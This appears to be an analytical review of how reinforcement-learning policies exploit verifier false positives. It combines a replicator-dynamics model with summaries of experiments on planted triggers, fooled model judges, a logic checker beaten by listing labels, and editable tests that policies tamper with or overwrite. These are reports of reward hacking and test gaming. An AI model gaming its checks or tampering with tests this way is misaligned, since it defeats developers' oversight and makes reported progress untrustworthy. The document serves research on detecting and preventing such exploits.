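When a verifier makes systematic false positives, consistently accepting wrong answers that contain a certain pattern (the trigger), the policy can earn reward by writing the trigger as well as by answering correctly. If the policy can produce the trigger more reliably than correct answers, training makes the trigger more common, which raises the verifier's false-positive rate. Accuracy then stalls or collapses, depending mostly on whether the policy still solves the problem when it writes the trigger.

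### A small model of how an exploit spreads

A simplified model with two behaviours shows the mechanism. In honest work, the policy tries to solve the problem, and the verifier accepts its response with probability a. In the exploit, the policy writes a wrong response that contains the trigger, which the verifier accepts with probability s.

Suppose each behaviour's share of the responses grows at a rate equal to its own average reward minus m, the average reward of all responses. Biologists use the same rule, called replicator dynamics, to describe natural selection. The exploit's share grows at the rate s − m and the share of honest work at a − m, so m cancels out of the comparison:

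log-odds(t) = log-odds(0) + (s − a) × t

The log-odds here are the natural logarithm of the ratio of exploits to honest responses. Time is in arbitrary units because the number of training steps per unit depends on the learning rate.

For example, suppose a policy solves 20% of problems, a trigger always fools the verifier, and the policy initially produces one exploit for every 1,000 honest responses. The log-odds of an exploit start at −6.9 and rise by 0.8 per unit of time, so exploits become as common as honest responses after about 8.6 units.

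| Time | Responses with the trigger | Verifier reward | Accuracy | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.22 | 19.5% | 3.0% | 0.97 |
| 8.6 | 50% | 0.60 | 10.0% | 56% | 0.44 |
| 12 | 94% | 0.95 | 1.3% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 17.3 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.02% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

At time 4, nearly halfway to parity, accuracy has fallen by only half a point. By time 12, the policy gets almost nothing right, but its verifier reward has risen to 0.95.

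If a pattern in the output makes the verifier accept wrong answers, the policy gains reward from the pattern and uses it more, so the false-positive rate rises. Systematic false negatives, by contrast, tend to become less common as the policy learns to avoid them.

In real training, a is not fixed, because the policy also gets better at solving problems honestly. If accuracy rises from 20% to 90%, the exploit's advantage shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1. If accuracy rose steadily from 20% to 100% in less than about 17 time units, a trigger that started at 1 in 1,000 would never reach parity. False negatives help preserve the exploit's advantage. If the verifier also rejects half of all correct answers, a can never exceed 0.5, so an exploit that always works keeps an advantage of at least 0.5 however good the policy becomes.

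### How much time does rarity buy?

In the small model, starting out rare delays a trigger only a little. A trigger that starts at one in a million takes about 17 units of time to reach parity, only twice as long as one that starts at one in a thousand.

But the policy has to sample a trigger before training can reinforce it. With 256 rollouts per step, a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears about once every four steps, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 appears about once every 3,900 steps. A run of 500 steps has a 12% chance of producing the rarer response.

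The small model also assumes natural-gradient updates, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) relates such updates to replicator dynamics for policies that compute probabilities with a softmax, as language models do. Rad and colleagues obtain the same growth rule for a version of GRPO that penalizes each step for moving away from the previous policy.

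Their equation for plain GRPO has an extra factor, because a behaviour that the policy rarely samples also gets few updates. With two behaviours, this factor is twice the product of their shares, and it multiplies the growth rate of the log-odds. Solving the equation for the example above shows that a trigger that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to reach parity. A trigger that starts in 1 in 1,000 responses spends roughly nine-tenths of that time below 1%.

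Experiments with real model judges fit this slower version better. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with a judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of empty response that some judges wrongly accept, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they calculated each pattern's "exposure" by multiplying the share of responses that showed the pattern by the share of problems on which the judge accepted it. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per response.

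Across the 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge, the step at which exploitation began was almost inversely proportional to exposure. By the time exploitation began, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards from the pattern. The runs cover a fairly narrow range of exposures, so they don't establish how long the policy would take to start exploiting a one-in-a-million trigger.

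The original model produced the patterns too rarely to learn to exploit the judge. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses showed any of the 14 patterns, and it never exploited the judge in three control runs of 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on examples of the patterns before they could study exploitation.

### A trigger that costs nothing to add

In the small model, the policy must choose between using the trigger and trying to solve the problem, but some triggers allow both. If the verifier accepts every response that contains the word "Certainly", the policy can open with that word and then work through the problem as before. Training still makes the trigger more common, because it raises the acceptance rate from a to 1. Accuracy doesn't fall, because the rest of the response is the same.

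Accuracy also stops improving. As long as some responses lack the trigger, the verifier rewards the correct ones among them and rejects the incorrect ones, so the policy can still learn to solve the problem. Once every response contains the trigger, all the rewards in a group are 1, every advantage is 0, and the policy barely changes. Final accuracy therefore depends on how much the policy learned before that point.

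At that point, the reward no longer favours a correct solution over a wrong one with the same trigger. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse such ties using a mathematical model in which training can only change the mix of several fixed behaviours. They prove that the behaviours with the highest reward displace all the others, and that among equally rewarded behaviours, whichever was more common at the start pulls further ahead. If most responses that begin with "Certainly" go on to solve the problem properly, this effect favours responses that include the solution. The effect stops once the less rewarded behaviours have disappeared, because the remaining ones all earn the same reward.

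### Planted false positives in the arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger in the arithmetic task they used for false negatives. Two verifiers accepted any response containing a keyword, which was "Certainly" for one and "python" for the other. Two others accepted near misses, one allowing an error of less than 10% of the correct answer and the other less than 100%. For a sum whose answer is 79.637, the stricter verifier accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6, and the looser one anything between 0 and about 159.3. The table gives accuracy in percent on new problems, for a single answer and for the best of 16.

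| Systematic false positives in training | Qwen, one answer | Qwen, any of 16 | OLMo, one answer | OLMo, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| none (clean training) | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| responses with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| near misses within 10% | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| near misses within 100% | 66.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 68.2 |
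| responses with "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

With "Certainly", both models learned to open with the word and then work through the sum, mostly correctly. Their accuracy settled 21 points (Qwen) and 39 points (OLMo) below the level reached with clean training. With "python", the accuracy of both models ended far below where it had started.

The plateaus reflect less learning than they seem to. The untrained Qwen model gets 53.3% of single answers right at a sampling temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, which makes its choice of tokens less random. Much of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3% may therefore come from more consistent sampling rather than better arithmetic.

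By about step 50, the near-miss verifiers had a false-positive rate close to 1. Almost every rollout then earned a reward, so the rewards provided little useful training signal. Accuracy stalled but did not collapse, because the policy still had to do most of the arithmetic to get close to the correct answer. For OLMo, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell below its level before training, so the model had become more consistent without solving a wider range of problems.

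Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. With a two-sided tolerance, the correct answer is in the middle of the accepted range, so a policy that makes small mistakes is safest aiming for it. If the correct answer is 79.637 and the verifier accepts only answers up to 10% above it, a policy that aims for 79.637 gets no reward when it comes out slightly low. It does better by aiming for about 83.6, the middle of the range.

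### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Both models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, rather than simply inserting the word "python" into an otherwise normal solution. In one response to the sum above, the code was reasonable but the "output" was −33.054, which was in effect an arbitrary number because no program had run.

GRPO reinforces whole responses, including whatever usually accompanies the trigger. Barzdukas and colleagues show this in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions under one of two names, chosen about equally often. As Alice, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as Bob it did the reverse. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers and not the choice of name. The model began calling itself Alice almost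 every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to 0, even though they were the same questions with a different label.

To measure what accompanies a trigger, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain trigger t

A* is the advantage a response would get from a perfect verifier. In a group of four rollouts with two correct, each correct rollout has A* = +1 and each incorrect one has A* = −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is the average A* of the responses that contain it. If the trigger appears only in the two correct rollouts, this average is +1. If it appears in one correct and one incorrect rollout, the average is 0. A negative value means responses with the trigger tend to be worse than the others in their group. This is only a correlation, so the trigger itself may not make responses better or worse.

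They tested whether this number predicts the outcome of training by planting many different triggers. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and listed the trigrams (sequences of three tokens) that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. Removing trigrams with non-alphabetic tokens left 149, of which 30 had a positive conditional advantage and 119 had a negative one. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 positive trigrams and for a random quarter of the negative ones, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing the trigram. Their four published examples illustrate the pattern.

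| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | to repeat the instructions in the prompt |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | to use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | to use the phrase in a normal solution |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | to solve the sum without the phrase |

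Frequent triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Less frequent triggers tended to disappear when their conditional advantage was negative, but could still spread when it was positive, because clean learning also makes the phrases in correct solutions more common.

The small model does not predict that disappearance. The verifier accepted every response with "let me verify", so the phrase should have kept spreading until honest work earned the same reward. Egashira and colleagues explain that the oracle reward did not reinforce the phrase, but the policy was training on the verifier's reward, which did. Honest work may also have spread faster than the phrase. At the start, a batch of 256 rollouts would contain about 15 with the phrase and 41 correct answers, so most of the rewards went to ordinary correct solutions.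 As accuracy approached 89%, the phrase's advantage became small.

Gupta and Joshi say the loss of accuracy in these results follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but the four examples don't fit a simple product. "Let me verify" has a product of about −0.008 and did almost no harm, while "add the first" has one of about +0.011 and led to a clear plateau. Frequency affects whether the trigger spreads, and conditional advantage affects both whether it spreads and what happens to accuracy if it does.

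The range of frequencies was also narrow. Even the rarest trigrams appeared in about one response in twenty, compared with one in a thousand in the earlier example. The runs were set to last 300 steps, fewer than the main runs, and 18 of them hit a time limit before reaching 300.

### When the exploit is weaker or out of reach

Making the trigger less reliable protected the policy. In some runs, the keyword and near-miss rules accepted a wrong response only 80% or 50% of the time. With the "python" keyword at 80%, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a clean verifier.

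In the small model, this depends on s, the fraction of the time that the exploit works. An exploit that works 50% of the time beats honest work when accuracy is 20%, but loses to it once accuracy passes 50%. If the exploit works 80% of the time, honest work doesn't beat it until accuracy passes 80%. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at s = 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low. But conditional advantage is defined using a perfect verifier's scores, so it doesn't depend on how often the exploit works.

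The plateaus under "Certainly" and the near-miss rules also rose as the rules became less reliable. If every response contains "Certainly" and the rule works 80% of the time, the verifier accepts all correct responses and 80% of incorrect ones. This is a random false-positive error with J = 0.2, and the policy can still learn from it slowly.

Some triggers are hard for a model to produce reliably. Egashira and colleagues tested verifiers that accepted any response within a certain length range. The false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3, and training was delayed but did not stall. Wider ranges were easier to hit and raised the rate to around 0.5, with a more visible plateau in training. A range around 300 tokens harmed training most, probably because responses also settle near that length in clean training.

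The same verifier can also harm one policy but not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined training for both base models had no effect on it. But when the verifier rewarded "Certainly", the model plateaued well below the base models. When the verifier rewarded near misses, the model collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. The researchers suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little incentive to improve.

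Other changes to the experiment made less difference. The three outcomes (plateau with "Certainly", plateau with near misses, collapse with "python") recurred across three random seeds and with OLMo3-32B, so they are not limited to very small models. Two other training algorithms gave similar results, except that the near-miss plateau began to decline slightly after about step 200 under Dr. GRPO. Adding the rule that rejected correct answers in a common format also changed little, presumably because the policy soon stopped using that format.

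### Beyond arithmetic

The arithmetic experiments show that exploitable false positives can ruin training, but not how often real verifiers have triggers that a policy can find. The researchers chose the triggers themselves, and each rule depended on one simple property of the response. As they acknowledge, real verifiers may have several interacting flaws that depend on the problem as well as the response. The task was also unusually easy to learn honestly, and an exploit would keep its advantage for longer on a task where honest accuracy stays low. The policy also only wrote out sums, so it couldn't edit a test file or probe a grader over many attempts.

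Lyu and colleagues fill part of this gap by using judges with real flaws, although they artificially raised the frequency of the exploits. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In one further pair of runs, the policy first adopted a pattern that the judge accepted 61% of the time rather than one accepted 90% of the time, because the policy initially wrote the less accepted pattern several times as often.

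How often the judges accepted honest work also mattered. The policy exploited judges only on hard problems, where they accepted about 20% of its responses early in training, and never on easy ones, where they accepted more than 60%. GRPO contributes to this difference because it gives an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones. In another run, the researchers expected a fake system message to spread, but it never did. The judge accepted it 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary responses 26% of the time, so it had almost no advantage over them.

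Once an exploit dominates, a new pattern must earn more reward than that exploit to spread, instead of just more than honest answers. In three of four runs with a suitable pair of patterns, the pattern that the judge accepted more often started later but had replaced the other by step 300. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing the pattern that was accepted more often before it could spread.

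Programming experiments show similar competition. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with planted loopholes. In one setup, the policy could earn full reward by passing only the example tests printed in the prompt. Before training, most responses that did so were ordinary incorrect programs and few hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding came to dominate. This is probably because hard-coding passes the visible tests every time, whereas an ordinary incorrect program passes them only by luck.

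Deng and colleagues define cheating as dominant from the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. How often a policy cheated before training did not by itself determine when this happened. Cheating became dominant earlier with more rollouts per prompt, as expected if the policy must first find the exploit by chance. It also became dominant earlier when problems were ordered from easy to hard than with many other orders. They suggest that correct programs are rarer on the hard problems and so compete less with the exploit. The timing varied even between runs with identical settings, because each run depends on which responses the policy happens to sample.

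### Why error rates measured before training mislead

A false-positive rate measured before training is an average over the wrong answers that the policy writes at that point. If few of those answers contain the trigger, the rate is low and J is close to 1. The "python" rule had a very low initial false-positive rate, so judged by initial J, its verifier would have looked much better than one with random false positives at a rate of 50% (J = 0.5). But training with the "python" rule left Qwen with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 82.2% after training with the random false positives.

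Measuring J again during training would reveal the rising false-positive rate, but it would not predict a collapse. The theory of random errors predicts a decline when J is below zero, and the planted verifiers' J could never fall that low because they accepted every correct response. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change over time and argue that the current J still gives the current direction of learning, but under the "python" rule accuracy fell even though J was not negative.

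The theory fails here because it treats all wrong responses to a prompt as equally likely to earn a reward. Correct responses earned at least as much reward on average as incorrect ones, but the incorrect ones included both ordinary mistakes, which earned nothing, and "python" responses, which always earned a reward. Reinforcing "python" also makes the word more likely on every problem, whereas reinforcing one correct sum makes the next sum only slightly more likely to be correct.

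A judge's overall accuracy was similarly misleading in experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A fine-tuned judge marked 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly (averaged over right and wrong ones), compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. The policy's ordinary answers almost never took that form, so the accuracy figures barely reflected this weakness.

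## When have models exploited real verifiers during training?

Policies have learned to exploit model judges, a rule-based logic checker and editable test code without anyone planting a trigger. In the best-documented cases, the verifier reward and the oracle reward rose together for a few hundred steps and then diverged. Most of these results come from training a single policy against a single verifier, so they are weak evidence of how often exploitation happens.

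### A fine-tuned maths judge

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on maths problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. Hugging Face's rule-based checker marked each answer, and a small language model then judged the answers that the checker had rejected. The checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, so a wrong answer could usually earn a reward only if the judge accepted it.

One of the judges was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as released, and another was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning improved the judge on both of the usual measures, raising recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

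At each checkpoint, GPT-4o marked the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions to estimate the oracle reward. On the DeepScaleR dataset, the reward from the fine-tuned judge stayed close to the oracle reward for about 450 steps, then rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply. Most of the exploits were single-character answers, such as an opening brace, or long strings of meaningless text.

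One published example shows how a single character could pass. The correct answer is 0.3, and the judge wrote that the set {0.3} is equivalent, although the policy never wrote that set. The judge seems to have filled in the missing answer from the reference in its prompt.

The same judge failed on two other datasets. The table compares policies trained with the judge to policies trained with the rules alone. Scores for the first two datasets are averages over six maths benchmarks. WebInstruct-Verified covers general science, so its scores are from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

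| Training data | Step at which the rewards separated | Score before training | Rules alone | Rules and fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | about 450 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | about 400 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | about 200 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

The maths scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect the damage at the end of training. On DeepScaleR, a developer who kept only the best checkpoint would have had a slightly better model than the one trained with rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, the gap between the two rewards reached about 0.2, and the policy finished no better than it started.

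xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative judge (one that gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first), showed no sign of being exploited during training on DeepScaleR. At step 550, the verifier reward was 0.556 and the oracle reward was 0.553. The gap between the two stayed below 0.004 throughout, and the policy's accuracy on a hard competition benchmark peaked in the final steps.

Policies may not exploit every judge that writes out its reasoning. The original DeepSeek judge also does so, and the policy trained with it showed no sign of exploitation. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit this judge's flaws. But the same policy exploited the fine-tuned version, even though the original judge accepted meaningless text about twice as often as the fine-tuned one in static tests. Luck may partly explain the difference, since there was apparently only one run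 for each judge and dataset.

### Policies that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete collapse, in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the policy's KL divergence from the starting model surged. This collapse led to the discovery that stock phrases fool large judges.

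Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:", which contains no answer, so at most about 6% of the outputs could have been correct.

The policy probably only had to learn to end its response early for this exploit, not to produce new text, because step-by-step solutions often begin with such a phrase. Ending early also removes the part of the response where a mistake could appear.

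Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, found that such a collapse depends partly on chance. They trained policies against a Qwen3-30B judge that answers only yes or no, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The false-positive collapse occurred in 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K. Li and colleagues had searched for short strings that fool the judge, but they did not show these to the policies. According to Gupta and Joshi, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, and collapsing policies converged on the exploit within about 170 steps.

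The damage was concentrated in a few runs. Gupta and Joshi report a mean of 655 false positives per run over ten seeds but a median of 168, so the five worst runs must have produced at least 87% of the total. Li and colleagues report a true accuracy after training of 15.4% with this judge and 19.0% with a version hardened against such responses. An average like this understates the harm in a collapsed run and overstates it in the others.

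### Judges of steps, rubrics and programs

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution instead of only its final answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Agrawal and colleagues used such a model's scores as the reward for the whole response. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained reward while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. Tiwari and colleagues found that 43% of the reward a policy had gained disappeared when they rephrased its responses, which suggests that much of the improvement was in wording rather than reasoning.

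Judges that score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria, can fail more gradually. Gupta and Joshi cite Mahmoud and colleagues' study of medical questions, in which the judge credited responses with meeting more criteria as training went on. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

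A policy may also fool the oracle. Gupta and Joshi report that Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, and used a separate "gold" judge as the oracle to measure progress. The policies learned to fool the gold judge as well, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. Huang and colleagues could see the exploitation in their runs because GPT-4o rejected most of the responses that the fine-tuned judge accepted. If an exploit fools both models, both reward curves rise and the run looks successful.

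Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP with a model judge in place of the tests. The judge read each program and predicted which tests it would pass, and the researchers ran the real tests to measure the policy's true performance. Before training, the policy's mean reward was 0.487. Its best reward was 0.900 after training with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

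The smaller judge therefore gave only about half of the clean improvement. Gupta and Joshi classify this as a plateau, but the scores don't show that the policy exploited the judge. Many unexploitable errors by the judge could have produced the same result. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge with one seed and say that their comparison does not isolate the cause of the gap. To show exploitation, they would need evidence that the policy's wrong programs increasingly shared some property that the judge rewards.

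### A logic checker that accepts lists

Policies can also exploit a deterministic checker if it tests less than the task requires. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model must give a general rule that explains the labels, such as that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

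The checker applies the response to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it labels them correctly. It does not compare the response with a reference rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways. A response that just lists the eastbound trains by name passes, even though it contains no general rule.

To measure the oracle reward, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and reapplied the same response. A real rule still works because the colors and other properties haven't changed, but a list of the old names fails.

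Two copies of Olmo-3-7B were each trained for about 500 steps. In the run with the ordinary checker, the verifier reward and the oracle reward stayed together until about step 250. The verifier reward then kept rising while the oracle reward levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. No gap opened in the other run, where the reward came from the renamed puzzles. Because the runs differed only in the verifier, this is good evidence that the weak check caused the shortcut, though each condition had only one run.

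Helff and colleagues also tested released models for the shortcut on 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table gives results for the 250 puzzles in the hardest tier.

| Model | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
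| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |

The eight models that the researchers believe had no RLVR training, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts at any difficulty. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to RLVR-trained models. But two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced none, and GPT-5 nano alone produced almost three quarters of all the shortcuts. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and nobody outside the company knows whether those models ever trained against a checker with this flaw. The released models are therefore much weaker evidence than the controlled training runs.

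The comparison between the two larger OLMo models is more informative because OLMo-3.1 32B had the same training setup as OLMo-3 32B but more reinforcement learning. OLMo-3.1 32B produced 13 shortcuts across all four tiers, while OLMo-3 32B produced none. This fits the idea that longer training gives a policy more chances to discover an exploit, although 13 in 1,000 is few.

Some responses disguised the list as a rule. Helff and colleagues worry that training may reward concealment. A simpler explanation is that the models wrote a rule because the task's format calls for one. This checker gives the same reward for a plain list as for a disguised one, so it doesn't favor disguise.

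### Tests that the policy can rewrite

In some programming environments, the policy can change the code that marks its work. Khalifa and colleagues built one called Countdown-Code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes it as a controlled environment where researchers can separate the verifier's reward from true success. The weakness was therefore deliberate, unlike those in the maths judges, but policies trained without examples of tampering still had to discover that tampering increases their reward.

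Gupta and Joshi report that only 2 of 8 models learned to tamper with the tests through reinforcement learning alone. Their true reward plateaued while the verifier reward kept rising.

In other runs, Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on solutions written by another model, of which 1.2% contained tampering. Two of these six models, both from the Qwen family, began to exploit the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The exploit peaked at 80% to 90% of their rollouts, and their true reward collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, exploited the tests rarely or not at all. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites this study as evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify exploits that models learned in earlier fine-tuning.

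The share of models that learned the exploit rose only from a quarter to a third, which could easily be chance with so few models. The outcomes differed more clearly, with true reward collapsing in the fine-tuned models but only stalling in the others. An exploit that starts out more common competes with fewer correct programs, because the policy has had less time to learn to write them.

Wu and Tang observed a policy whose early attempts to overwrite its evaluator failed and became less common, before a later version of the exploit worked and spread. Gupta and Joshi call this a rebound. In one case, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, ended up exploiting the evaluator in 99.9% of its responses and solved only 1.2% of the LeetCode problems. Its accuracy was 12.0% when the researchers penalized responses that their detector associated with the exploit, so the model could have learned to solve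 more of the problems.

The replicator model from the previous section may explain the rebound. An exploit that fails gets no reward and becomes less common relative to honest solutions, but a variant that works can still spread later. A falling rate of attempted exploits therefore doesn't show that training has removed the problem.

Both experiments used environments made for research. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has published a training study of verifiers for tasks in which a model acts over many steps, and that the evidence on these verifiers comes from audits. This claim is too strong if it includes work at AI companies. Helff and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking in production reinforcement learning as one of their sources for exploits such as overwriting unit tests, deleting assertions and ending a program early to get a passing score.

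### How the policies reached the exploits

The cases differ in how close the exploit was to what the policy already did.

| Study | Verifier | Exploit | Effect on true performance | Extent of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | rules and a fine-tuned 1.5B judge | single characters, meaningless text | oracle reward separates after 200 to 450 steps | one policy, three datasets |
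| Zhao and colleagues | 72B judge | stock openers | at most about 6% of outputs can be correct | one collapsed run |
| Li and colleagues | 30B yes-or-no judge | mostly empty outputs | collapse | 8 of 20 runs |
| Helff and colleagues | logic checker | lists of labels | plateau from about step 250 | one run |
| Khalifa and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi report | editable tests | tampering with the tests | plateau, or collapse after fine-tuning on examples | 2 of 8 models, and 2 of 6 after fine-tuning |
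| Wu and Tang, as Gupta and Joshi report | editable evaluator | overwriting the evaluator | 1.2% of problems solved | Phi-4-mini |

A policy can produce an empty response or a lone opener just by stopping early. Listing the eastbound trains is also easy, because the puzzle already gives the labels. Tampering with a test harness is harder because the policy must write working code, which may be why most models in Countdown-Code never learned to do it and why the early attempts in Wu and Tang's experiment failed.

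Single characters and meaningless text are rare in ordinary maths solutions, but Huang and colleagues had sampled about 3.7 million responses by step 450, using 1,024 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the original policy generated an empty exploit pattern about once in 9,200 responses. At that rate, 3.7 million responses would contain about 400 such patterns.

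Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned policies collected a similar number of rewarded exploits before exploitation began. The match is rough because the models were different and a judge does not accept every attempt, but it shows why a flaw can stay hidden in a small experiment and appear in a larger one. Onset steps from different studies are also directly comparable only if the studies use a similar number of rollouts per step.

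### How scarce honest reward was

Gupta and Joshi report that the rebound in Wu and Tang's experiments happened most readily when legitimate reward was scarce, as the replicator model predicts. Huang and colleagues' three datasets show the same pattern, with exploitation starting sooner where the rule-based checker accepted fewer correct answers. It began after about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, where the checker accepted about 94% of correct answers, about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 (about 88%) and about 200 steps on WebInstruct-Verified (about 47%).

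If this pattern is causal, the rules' false negatives helped the policy exploit the judge's false positives. The judge could restore some of the lost rewards, but it also rejected many correct answers. Three datasets are too few to establish causation, and they also differ in subject and difficulty.

Scarcity may also explain conflicting results for general-verifier, a fine-tuned judge that writes out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues detected no exploitation on Skywork-OR1 when general-verifier judged only the answers that the rules had rejected. Li and colleagues report that exploitation persisted when general-verifier provided the reward. If it was their only source of reward, correct answers may have received less reward than they did with the rules in place. The results could also differ because of the policy or chance.

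A policy can exploit a verifier even when correct solutions often earn reward, though. On DeepScaleR, the policy trained with xVerify had an oracle reward of 0.52 at step 450, so a policy that wasn't exploiting its verifier was solving about half of the problems when the other run went wrong. In static tests, the fine-tuned judge accepted only 29.5% of single-symbol answers. If that rate held in training, single-symbol answers would have earned less reward on average than real attempts at a typical problem.

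Two things could have given the exploit an advantage. The policy may have found a particular symbol that the judge accepted much more often than average. The exploit may also have spread first on the hardest problems, where the policy rarely earned reward by answering correctly.

Difficulty alone did not lead GPT-5 mini to use the shortcut on the train puzzles. At low reasoning effort, it solved only 8% of the hardest puzzles but never used the shortcut. At high effort, it solved 44% and used the shortcut on 59 of the 250. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computation helps the model find shortcuts as well as real rules.

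### Seeds and model families

The experiment by Li and colleagues is the only one here that shows how much the outcome varies between seeds. If half of all runs collapse, a researcher who trains once has an even chance of seeing no problem, and one who trains three times has a one-in-eight chance. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate, since 5 collapses in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The difference between MATH and GSM8K may therefore be due to chance.

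This weakens the negative results more than the positive ones, because a single run in which the verifier reward rises and the oracle reward falls shows that a policy can exploit a verifier, while a single run without exploitation doesn't rule it out. The xVerify result is more convincing than most because the judge also rejected nearly all the bogus answers in static tests.

Model families seem to differ in how readily they exploit verifiers, but they have not been tested equally. Both models that collapsed after fine-tuning on examples of tampering were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted under the same conditions. Models from other families have also exploited verifiers. Olmo-3-7B learned to list labels, and Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite its evaluator. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, so there is much less evidence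 about other families.

Three of the four maths and logic cases in the table (Huang, Zhao and Helff) show exploitation in only one pairing of policy and verifier each. Li and colleagues' main result also comes from one pairing, though they saw exploitation again with a 7-billion-parameter policy and with the verifier general-verifier. Only Khalifa and colleagues compared many policies on the same task, and most of the models did not learn the exploit in their environment.

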